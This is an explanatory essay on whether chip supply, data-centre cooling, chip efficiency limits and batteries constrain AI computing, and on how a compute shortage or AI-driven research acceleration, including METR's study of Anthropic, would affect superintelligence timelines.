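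A government could test the limit on chip supply much sooner by pooling the country's computing power. Epoch AI calculated that by the end of 2027, a national project could complete a training run of roughly the size projected for 2030, for a smaller share of GDP than the Apollo programme took. Electricity for the project would be easier to supply than chips.

The leading AI companies' computing power can also grow faster than the world's total if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and OpenAI's use had been growing about fourfold a year. If the three companies' combined use grew at that rate while the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years. A worldwide shortage could therefore mostly affect everyone else until around 2028.

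## Do heat and batteries limit AI computing?

Cooling and batteries affect how quickly and cheaply companies can build data centres, but neither is likely to cap total AI computing. A power station already gets rid of about as much heat as a data centre of the same size. Battery life is a serious problem for robots, but training a superintelligent AI doesn't require them. Chip efficiency matters more for forecast dates. Present chip technology could probably become about 200 times as efficient before it reaches its physical limits, though some researchers think the practical gains are almost over.

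### From air to liquid

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, because it moves nothing and stores almost no energy. A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) of power therefore gives off about 1 GW of heat.

AI hardware gives off more and more heat in the same space. Before the AI boom, a server rack, a cabinet about the size of a large fridge, typically drew 5 to 10 kilowatts (kW). Nvidia says the main rack in its current generation, Vera Rubin, holds 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. Estimates put its power draw at around 200 kW, up from about 120 kW for the previous generation. Nvidia packs the chips this tightly so that short copper connections can make them work like one giant chip. Li (2026) reports in *China writes its first national liquid-cooling standard as AI racks approach 1MW* that this density is forcing changes in cooling, power delivery and data centre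 design at the same time.

Air can't carry that much heat out of a rack. The heat a flow removes each second equals its volume per second times the heat a cubic metre absorbs per degree times the rise in temperature. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per degree, and a cubic metre of water-based coolant absorbs about 4,000. The table assumes a temperature rise of 15°C for air and 10°C for coolant, and a rack front of 1.2 square metres.

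| Rack power | Air needed per second | Air speed | Coolant needed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kW | 0.6 m³ | 0.5 m/s | 0.25 litres |
| 200 kW | 11 m³ | 9 m/s | 5 litres |
| 1,000 kW | 56 m³ | 46 m/s | 25 litres |

Cooling a 1,000 kW rack with air would take a wind of about 167 kilometres an hour, well above hurricane force, while liquid cooling would need only 25 litres of coolant a second.

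Vera Rubin racks use liquid for everything. Parker (2026), in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article on Nvidia's blog, calls them the first systems in which liquid cools every chip and networking component, with no fans. The loop works as follows:

1. Pumps send coolant into the rack at 45°C. It is three parts water and one part propylene glycol, a kind of antifreeze.
2. The coolant flows through cold plates, hollow metal blocks that sit on the chips, and absorbs their heat. It leaves at about 55°C.
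3. Pipes carry it outdoors to dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator and pass the heat to the outside air.
4. The coolant returns to the rack at 45°C and goes round again.

The high temperature is the main advantage. Heat flows on its own only from warmer things to cooler ones, so a system that needs coolant at 20°C must use chillers (refrigeration machines) whenever the weather is warmer than that. Coolant at 55°C can lose heat to outdoor air on almost any day. Business Today's *NVIDIA says its new liquid cooling system can reduce water and energy* cites industry estimates that each extra degree cuts the energy cost of cooling by about 4%.

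### Water or electricity

Most older data centres save electricity by letting some of their cooling water evaporate in towers, which carries the heat away. SlashGear's *Nvidia's New Data Centers Run Way Hotter Than You'd Expect* reports that 70–80% of the water used this way is lost. Nvidia estimates that a conventional system consumes about 2.6 million gallons (10 million litres) per megawatt a year. At that rate, a 1 GW data centre would consume about 27 million litres a day, as much as 90,000 people use at home if each uses 300 litres.

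A closed loop with chillers uses almost no water but more electricity. Nvidia's warmer loop avoids much of this trade-off in suitable climates. On a 40°C afternoon in Arizona, the air is only five degrees below the temperature the coolant needs to reach before it returns to the rack, and SlashGear expects sites there to keep using chillers. Ali Heydari, who directs data centre cooling at Nvidia, says that sites in some climates may need chillers for about 1% of the year, or 88 hours. Nvidia's claim of zero water consumption excludes the water that many power stations use for cooling.

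The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. According to Nvidia, cooling has historically taken up to 40% of a data centre's electricity. If computing takes the other 60%, the PUE is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67.

Comparing PUEs understates the energy saved by a fanless design, because fans inside servers count as computing equipment. Suppose a site uses 100 megawatts (MW) for its servers, including 10 MW for their fans, and 20 MW for everything else. Its PUE is 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2. If it removes the fans and changes nothing else, its total power use falls to 110 MW, but its PUE rises to 110 ÷ 90 = 1.22.

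### Does cooling cap total computing?

Getting rid of a gigawatt of heat is a familiar engineering problem. A nuclear power station turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so one that generates 1 GW has to dispose of about 2 GW of heat on site. A data centre that uses all of that electricity releases about 1 GW of heat, half as much as the power station. Power supply would therefore usually limit a data centre's size before cooling did.

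Better cooling lets a site do more computing with the same grid connection, but the gain comes only once. Epoch AI allows for overheads of 40% at large AI sites, which corresponds to a PUE of 1.4 at full load. Reducing it to 1.1 would leave room for 1.4 ÷ 1.1 = 1.27 times as many chips. If AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, that equals about three months of growth. Even going from a PUE of 1.67 to a perfect 1 would equal only about seven months.

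The financial savings are also small. Nvidia says a 50 MW site could save more than $4 million a year on energy and water for cooling. Running 50 MW nonstop costs about $38 million a year at the electricity price in Epoch's 2024 study, so the saving equals about a tenth of the power bill. The power bill is small compared with the cost of the chips.

Cooling can still delay a project. An old air-cooled data hall needs new pipes, pumps and heat exchangers, and often stronger floors, before it can hold the latest racks. In a hot place, a site's owner has to buy chillers that sit idle for most of the year and secure enough grid power to run them on the hottest days, or else accept slower computing at those times.

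Companies including Google and SpaceX have proposed putting data centres in orbit, where solar panels can work almost without interruption and nobody has to wait for a grid connection. But there is no air or water to take the heat away, so it can leave only as radiation. The most that a surface can radiate depends on its absolute temperature *T*:

power per square metre = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × *T*⁴

A radiator at 50°C (323 kelvin) emits up to 617 watts per square metre from each side. To lose 1 GW through both sides, it needs an area of at least 0.8 square kilometres, and more if it absorbs heat from the Sun or the Earth. A radiator at 100°C could be more than 40% smaller, but the chips would have to tolerate the higher temperature.

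The solar panels would be larger still. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that turn a quarter of it into electricity would have to cover almost 3 square kilometres to supply 1 GW. An orbital data centre is physically possible, but its operator would have to launch all this material and replace chips that fail. It would make sense only if launches became cheap enough for this to cost less than waiting for power on the ground.

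### How efficient can chips become?

The less energy a chip needs for each operation, the more computing a given power supply allows. One physical limit comes from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 becomes a definite 0, so the memory has fewer possible states. Entropy, roughly the number of ways a system could be arranged, can't fall overall, so the surroundings have to gain what the memory loses, and they gain it as heat. The minimum is:

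*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Nvidia's H100 chip, running at its full 700 watts, uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's limit, but it doesn't mean chips could become that much more efficient. The limit is for erasing one bit, while a single multiplication switches hundreds or thousands of transistors. A transistor working at the limit would also make constant errors, and the chip must use energy to send data along its wires.

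In 2023, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, tried to estimate the improvement that is really available. CMOS is the technology behind practically all of today's processors. The researchers started with the simplest useful operation, multiplying two 4-bit numbers, and added up two costs:

- **Switching transistors.** A reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much energy as Landauer's limit. A very lean circuit would switch about 30 transistors per operation, while a more realistic one with control circuits might switch 3,000.
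- **Charging wires.** The energy depends on the length and number of the wires, on their capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage) and on the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors would shorten the wires. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, and the researchers thought that 0.1 volts might be possible at best.

The paper's central estimate, based on many simulations with a wide range of values for each input, was that CMOS chips could become about 207 times as efficient as the H100 at the same precision. One standard deviation is a factor of about five in each direction, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. The paper's figure for Landauer's limit leaves out the factor of ln 2, but the effect is small compared with these uncertainties.

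Chips have recently become about 40% more efficient each year. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement takes 16 years, so chips would reach the limit around 2038, starting from the H100 in 2022. If the limit is 40-fold, they would reach it around 2033. A 1 GW site with chips at the central, 207-fold limit could do about 4 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, twice the largest training run that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

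The limit also sets a minimum price for computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that a $30,000 H100 would use about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. If chips became free and 207 times as efficient, the same computing would cost only about $15 in electricity. That is roughly 2,200 times cheaper, far short of the millionfold fall that Cotra's forecast allowed. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones might save another factor of 16 in theory, which still isn't enough. However, Cotra assumed that prices would halve every two and a half years, and at that rate a 2,200-fold fall takes 28 years. The limit therefore doesn't change her median date of about 2050, but her probabilities for later decades look somewhat too high.

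Other kinds of hardware could get below the CMOS limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that a computer could avoid Landauer's limit if every operation were reversible, meaning that its inputs could always be worked out from its outputs. An ordinary AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. A reversible computer's circuits would have to recover most of the energy stored in their transistors rather than release it as heat. Ho and colleagues left such designs out of their estimate because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially.

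Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind cite a much more distant limit in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that computing power can't keep doubling every 18 months beyond 2250. They consider it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, and a limit more than 200 years later has no bearing on that. But Lloyd was describing an "ultimate laptop" that reaches the limits of physics. The CMOS estimate is a better guide for forecasters because it could start to matter in the 2030s.

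### Are hardware gains nearly over?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the useful gains will end long before chips reach their physical limits. He is an expert on running AI models with low-precision numbers, which has been one of the main sources of those gains. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, a blog post from December 2025, he argues as follows:

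1. A chip has to bring data to the place where it does the calculation. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheap, but moving data improves much more slowly. A manufacturer could easily build a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed, but its memory couldn't keep it busy.
2. The performance that graphics chips (GPUs) offer per dollar reached its peak around 2018. Later gains came from features that work only once, such as 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, special circuits for AI arithmetic and faster memory. Manufacturers have now used nearly all of them.
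3. Better designs for whole racks and data centres can still help, but those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.
4. Each equal step in AI's abilities needs a multiple of the previous resources. Improving chips used to cover this growing cost. Without them, spending has to grow exponentially, which leaves one or two more years of scaling.

He concludes from this that a superintelligence could not improve itself explosively either. In his view, chips would have little room left for improvement, and the design of today's models is already close to the physical optimum.

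The first step is well supported. According to Ho and colleagues, one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading a single bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number thus takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the operation itself, so chips are efficient only if they use each number many times after fetching it. The energy needed to fetch data also makes the estimate of a 207-fold improvement optimistic, because its model included mainly the short wires within the arithmetic circuits.

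A week later, Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego replied with a post called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu also leads the team at the company Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that control a chip's calculations. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that even the best training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, used only about 20% of their chips' maximum speed, and that running finished models often used less than 10%. He also argued that developers had hardly begun to train models with 4-bit numbers, and that the models of 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so the effects of clusters with more than 100,000 of the latest chips had yet to appear.

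Developers could get much more work out of the same chips. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that 4-bit training of a Llama model ran 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit training. If developers also raised the share of the chips' speed they use from 20% to 40%, the chips would do 3.8 times as much work. Perfect use would raise that to 9.5 times, close to the "next order of magnitude" that Together AI says better software and hardware design could bring. But nobody gets perfect use, and these gains, too, are available only once. Fu and Dettmers both count 4-bit numbers, but Dettmers treats them as a finished gain because chips already support them, while Fu treats them as a future gain because few models had used them yet.

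The 20% figure may also partly support Dettmers. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, for which its chips have a maximum speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If Fu measured against that maximum, the chips ran at roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. Meta's chips reached the same speed when it trained Llama 3.1 with 16-bit numbers, for which the maximum is about 10¹⁵. Doubling the maximum speed would then have achieved very little, as one would expect if the chips were mostly waiting for data. The comparison is rough, because the two models have quite different designs.

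Dettmers's claim that chips improved enough to offset the cost of scaling is much weaker. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, but chip efficiency has grown only 1.4-fold. Most of the growth in compute came from buying more chips and running them for longer, so developers' costs were already rising exponentially. If chips stopped improving, scaling would slow but not end. A tenfold increase in the computing capacity of the largest AI sites would take 33 months instead of 23 if their electric power kept growing 2.3-fold a year.

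Dettmers's second step is hard to test. Epoch AI's data show that performance per dollar is still rising, but he could answer that the rise comes from the features on his list. Nvidia says its Vera Rubin racks do up to ten times as much work per watt as the previous generation when running models. That would be a remarkable gain if the technology were near its limit, but "up to" describes the most favourable case, Nvidia is advertising its own product, and Dettmers had expected racks to improve until 2027.

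Dettmers's conclusion about AGI goes further than his evidence. The brain runs on 20 watts, so physics allows general intelligence on very little power, even if today's chips are a poor way to achieve it. He also counts a system as AGI only if it can do physical work. An AI that beat experts at every cognitive task but couldn't work in a factory wouldn't meet his definition, though it would meet most definitions that forecasters use. He still considers current AI useful, and wrote in January 2026 that AI agents should already be writing more than 90% of code and text.

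When the two men debated that month on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they still disagreed mainly about how much unused performance was left. Dettmers's period of one or two years lasts until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call his prediction wrong. But progress in 2026 was faster than most forecasters had expected, which is not what he had led readers to expect.

### Batteries in data centres

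Large training runs need a way to smooth their power use. In each step, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so their power draw can drop and recover within seconds. Power stations can't adjust that quickly, and the swings can disturb the local grid's voltage and frequency.

The amount of energy involved is small. If a 1 GW site's demand falls by half for five seconds, a battery has to absorb 500 MW for that time, which is 0.7 MWh. Batteries or capacitors inside the racks can do this. Developers can also keep demand steady by making the chips do meaningless calculations while they wait, but this wastes electricity. The problem therefore adds a little to the cost of training but doesn't limit the size of training runs.

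Batteries that last for hours can help a site get power sooner, because they make it easier to accept a grid connection that the utility can interrupt. Suppose the utility asks a 1 GW site to halve its demand for four hours. The site would need a 2 gigawatt-hour battery to keep all its chips running, which would cost $400 million at an assumed price of $200 per kilowatt-hour. That is a little over 1% of the $32 billion that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's site in Abilene, and a developer would gladly pay it to open a year earlier.

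Storage becomes much more expensive if it has to replace the grid altogether. The table shows the cost of running a 1 GW site from batteries alone, at the same assumed price:

| Period without other power | Storage needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 gigawatt-hours | $0.8 billion |
| 14 hours (a winter night) | 14 gigawatt-hours | $2.8 billion |
| 7 days (a very cloudy week) | 168 gigawatt-hours | $34 billion |

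Batteries to run a solar-powered site overnight would be affordable, but batteries to cover a cloudy week would cost more than the Abilene data center. The solar-powered site would need backup gas generators or have to slow its chips down. Batteries also don't generate electricity, so they can't make up for a lasting shortage of power stations.

Only these two uses could affect when superintelligence arrives, because they help developers run more chips sooner. The effect is probably small, since a developer without batteries can still burn gas on site or pause its work during the few hours when demand is highest.

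### Batteries in robots and phones

A robot has to carry its energy with it. Suppose a humanoid robot has a battery of 2 kilowatt-hours and draws 500 watts on average while it walks and lifts things. Its running time is:

2,000 watt-hours ÷ 500 watts = 4 hours

If the robot also carried an H100 running at full power, it would draw 1,200 watts and its battery would run out after an hour and 40 minutes. It therefore makes sense for a robot that relies on a large AI model to leave most of the computing to a data centre and receive its instructions by radio, though it still needs a small onboard computer for movements that can't wait for a reply.

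Working for 16 hours without a break would take 8 kilowatt-hours. At 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the battery would weigh 40 kilograms instead of 10, and the robot would use more power to carry it. Swapping batteries every four hours is simpler, and a robot that stays in one place can use a cable. Short battery life therefore makes robots less convenient and more expensive, but not impossible.

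A phone's battery limits how much text a large AI model can produce on it. For each token, a phone running a model with 100 billion 8-bit parameters has to read all of them from memory, which takes about 4 joules at 5 picojoules per bit. A 15 watt-hour battery holds 54,000 joules, enough for about 13,500 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words, even if the phone used no energy for anything else. A data centre can serve many users each time it reads the parameters, so it needs far less energy per token.

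None of this delays the creation of superintelligence, which can happen entirely in data centres. Better batteries would affect how soon such an AI could do physical work, such as building more chip factories. They could affect a forecast only if its milestone includes physical tasks, as Dettmers's definition of AGI does. Some forecasting questions also require AI to pass a robotics test, but four hours of battery life is probably enough.

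## Would a computing shortage delay superintelligence?

A shortage of chips or power would probably delay superintelligence by anywhere from a few weeks to several years. The delay depends on how much progress is still needed when the shortage begins, and on whether researchers need ever more compute to find better algorithms. Anthropic's recent experience is the best evidence on the second point, but experts interpret it in opposite ways. Its progress roughly doubled in speed even though its training compute didn't grow any faster, but the public doesn't know how much compute it added for experiments.

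### How long would the delay be?

Suppose superintelligence needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best models, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the wait is log 1,000 ÷ log 15 = 2.6 years. The middle column of the table shows the wait if compute grows more slowly but algorithms still improve at the same rate.

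| Growth in compute | Wait if algorithms improve regardless | Wait if algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 2x a year | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |
| None | 6.3 years | Centuries |

The last column assumes that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that good ideas get harder to find, so keeping up the same pace takes more experiments every year. If fivefold growth in compute supports threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency, a doubling of compute supports only 1.6-fold growth in efficiency. Effective compute then grows 3.2-fold (2 × 1.6).

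If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but in a simple version of this model they would improve by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed factor. A thousandfold improvement would then take about 900 years. That is an extreme result, and it leaves out any help from AI systems that do research.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute because, as Epoch AI suggests, much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of innovations that work better in larger training runs. If training runs stopped growing, the benefit from those innovations would stop growing too. Epoch also warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, so the threefold rate in the example is far from certain. If the rate were tenfold a year, a complete freeze in compute would mean a wait of only three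 years, provided the freeze didn't slow algorithmic progress.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this dependence into a forecast of METR's time horizons. They reasoned as follows:

1. An AI's time horizon depends on its effective compute.
2. Algorithms improve only through experiments. After an adjustment lasting some months, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.
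3. Developers split their R&D compute between experiments and training in roughly constant proportions. (The paper counts final training runs as part of R&D compute.)

Together these give:

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of R&D compute

The constant *c* comes from past data, since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates until 2025. If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon.

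To test part of the theory, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so they should differ only in compute. Across a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, each tenfold increase made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The fit was good, though the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. The researchers don't consider results from two families decisive.

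Under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. In a model that uses those forecasts, AI with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

A computing shortage would delay harder milestones more because more of the work would remain when the slowdown started. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year regardless, and a shortage starting one year from now cuts annual compute growth from fivefold to twofold. A milestone that needs 30 times today's effective compute would arrive about seven weeks late. One that needs 1,000 times would be nine or ten months late, and one that needs a million times would be two years late. A shortage could therefore delay the automation of AI research only slightly but delay ASI by years.

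If the levelling-off in the largest models is real, the delays would be longer. Using a curve that allows for it increases the projected delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

The biggest weakness is the second step. If experiments are the only input, adding AI researchers can't speed up progress, so the model rules out self-improvement on fixed hardware by assumption. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and an appendix adds human staff to the model. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%, a small difference. But that calculation is based on staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, and a company can add AI workers much faster than it can hire people.

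Recent data also fit the model poorly. The time horizon used to double every seven months and lately has doubled about every four. Under the model's equation, R&D compute growth should have risen from, say, fourfold a year to elevenfold, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute is growing only about fourfold a year.

### The case for slowing from 2027

Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027. He has argued that reinforcement learning yields little improvement for the compute it uses, and that companies could expand it so quickly only because they started from very little. Expanding reinforcement learning tenfold raises a model's total training compute by 9% if it starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half.

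*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's updated measurements, also predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of compute spending. Even so, it said the current rate suggested AGI in about three years.

The slowdown hadn't come by late 2026, and Kokotajlo, who had also worried about it, moved his forecast dates earlier. Ord's prediction starts in 2027, so it remains untested, but events so far suggest that companies found other ways to improve their models, or got more out of reinforcement learning than Ord expected.

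A second argument for a slowdown, which is harder to rebut, is that the leading companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's chips forever. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Production would then have to accelerate to prevent a slowdown, although annual investment is already approaching $1 trillion.

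If a company's compute growth fell from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold, the recent worldwide rate, its progress would slow moderately. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take 3.4 years instead of 2.8. If algorithmic progress depends on compute in the way Whitfill and colleagues assume, the same gain would take 4.2 years, and a time horizon that had doubled every four months would double every six.

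### Can AI improve itself on fixed hardware?

A company that couldn't get more chips might still make faster progress if AI took over the research. How long that could last depends on how well research labour can substitute for compute.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses this model:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Here, "R&D compute" means compute for experiments, and "labour" includes the help people get from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold increase would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, with meetings and thinking sped up as much as coding.

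With compute fixed, four times the labour gives about 2.1 times the pace (4^0.55). The formula also implies that a company could make up for losing half its experimental compute by raising labour about 1.8-fold.

That is generous to labour. A researcher with a hundred times as many ideas and no spare chips can't find out which of them work. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Greenblatt's formula and 0 if the inputs can't replace each other at all. For an elasticity of 0.5, with both inputs measured relative to today, the formula becomes:

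pace = 1 ÷ (0.55 ÷ labour + 0.45 ÷ compute)

In that case, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above 1 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 2.2 times today's. The table compares several elasticities using the same weights.

| Elasticity | 4x labour, same compute | 100x labour, same compute | 4x labour, half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4x | 35x | 2.0x |
| 1 | 2.1x | 13x | 1.6x |
| 0.5 | 1.7x | 2.2x | 0.96x |
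| 0 | 1x | 1x | 0.5x |

The assumed elasticity of substitution determines whether a hundredfold increase in labour leads to an explosion, but it makes little difference for modest increases unless substitution is almost impossible. Today's data come mostly from modest increases, so we can't learn much from them about a hundredfold increase, which is the more important case.

Published estimates of the weights differ less. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, cited by Whitfill and colleagues, gives labour a weight of about 0.67, compared with Greenblatt's 0.55. But both figures come from formulas with an elasticity of 1, which assume fairly easy substitution.

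The same OpenAI estimate suggests that self-improvement on fixed hardware would run down. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Those extra researchers speed up the work, but the next improvement is harder to find. The loop accelerates only if

labour's weight × returns to research × growth in labour per doubling of efficiency > 1

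where "returns to research" means how much growth in efficiency each unit of growth in research effort can sustain, and the last factor counts the doublings of labour. Ho and Whitfill put the returns at about 0.95. If labour only doubles each time, the product is 0.67 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.64, and progress slows down.

For the figure to exceed 1, each doubling of efficiency would have to roughly triple the effective labour. That could happen, because better models also do better research, but nobody has measured how much better. Results from the AI Futures Model are similarly divided, with the loop accelerating in 38% of simulations.

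AI systems that do research need chips to run on, as well as chips for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, a mostly human research team that loses half its experimental compute slows by 27%. A fully automated team that loses half of all its compute has half as many workers and runs half as many experiments, so it slows by 50%. Automation may therefore make companies more vulnerable to a chip or power shortage, even though it helps them get more from each chip.

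### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look any outsider has published at how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and whether any bottleneck would stop it.

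Anthropic shared internal surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. About 15 employees also gave interviews. In a few cases the company withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result includes unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. An earlier estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5, calculated without the newest models, was 1.7.

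METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its staff guessed that about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from AI, though they were very uncertain and disagreed somewhat. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* mentions hiring as another possible cause of the acceleration.

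A later statement from Anthropic fits the finding about training compute. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. These included some that advanced the frontier, and he credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms. A large site can finish a run that small in days, so a shortage would barely affect Anthropic's final training runs at their present size. It would mostly affect experiments and service to customers.

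The staff found no sign that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This suggests that a shortage won't slow AI down soon, but the staff weren't confident in their view, which had changed several times as they received more data. They were also studying one well-funded company that can outbid others for scarce chips, so the finding may not apply to less wealthy ones.

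According to Xataka, Anthropic redacted the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, as well as the analysis of several bottlenecks. These are the parts most relevant to whether a computing shortage would delay superintelligence. METR could say only that the evidence was missing and whether its conclusions relied on it.

The acceleration also looks smaller at OpenAI, and Tadepalli considers Google DeepMind's results on research automation closer to OpenAI's than to those METR describes at Anthropic. So Anthropic's doubling shouldn't be treated as typical of the whole industry.

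### Did AI or extra experiments cause the speed-up?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping if METR is right. She now works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted version. Her reasoning runs backwards from the result:

1. Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so better algorithms, which Anthropic calls "compute multipliers", must have arrived about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She uses 2 to 3, since AI may not have caused all of it.
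2. Researchers need both labour and experimental compute to find multipliers. If the two matter equally and compute stayed on trend, labour must have risen by the square of 2 to 3, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She therefore puts the current figure at perhaps tenfold.

Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up in Anthropic's informal staff polls, but METR treats those polls as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), also at METR, makes a more cautious calculation from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He notes that some of his colleagues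 disagree.

A slide attributed to Anthropic's share offering shows the company's compute multiplier for code rising ever more steeply from July 2024 to October 2026, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026). A multiplier of 4 means the company can train the same model with a quarter of the compute. But the vertical axis has no numbers, the points are illustrative, according to a footnote, and nobody has independently confirmed where the slide came from. The slide is therefore weak evidence that algorithms are improving faster, and it can't show whether labour or experiments produced the improvement.

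Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A power shortage in 2028 would then come too late to delay it. She also writes that Anthropic doubled its pace without unusual growth in experimental compute. If so, a shortage that only kept compute on its old trend would not have slowed the company.

Karthik Tadepalli thinks this overlooks the most obvious response to more productive researchers, which is to give them more chips. He notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. In Greenblatt's model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

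Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this to estimate AI's share of the acceleration. He argues that if AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, a sensible company also scales its R&D compute *K*-fold. Software progress then speeds up by *K*^0.55 from labour times *K*^0.45 from compute, which equals *K*. He attributes 55% of this speedup to labour, so AI's share of the whole acceleration falls from METR's 80% to 0.55 × 80% = 44%.

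In this version, AI has to make researchers 2.5 times as productive to make software progress 2.5 times as fast, compared with 5.3 times as productive in the same model if compute stays on trend. The lower figure is consistent with Kwa's estimate. It also makes Anthropic look more similar to OpenAI, whose researchers' answers implied an uplift of only about 1.3.

It also makes a shortage much more serious. If Anthropic had been unable to raise experimental compute above its old trend, a 2.5-fold boost from AI help would have sped up software progress by 2.5^0.55 = 1.7 times, and overall progress by only about 1.4 times instead of 2. The shortage would have removed more than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli similarly says that his result favours regulations that restrict R&D compute.

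He argues from what Anthropic should have done because he has no figures for what it did. METR's staff saw far more of the company's data, examined experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, and still put AI's share at about 80%. They may have already accounted for the extra chips. The material Anthropic removed includes the evidence that would settle this.

The calculation also assumes that each additional chip costs the company about as much as the last. With memory scarce in 2026, Anthropic may have had to pay much more, or take chips from paying customers. If each doubling of R&D compute made further compute 2.5 times as expensive, Anthropic's best response would be to add less than a third as many doublings as Tadepalli assumes. Labour's share of the credit would then rise from 55% to about 80%, before allowing for other causes.

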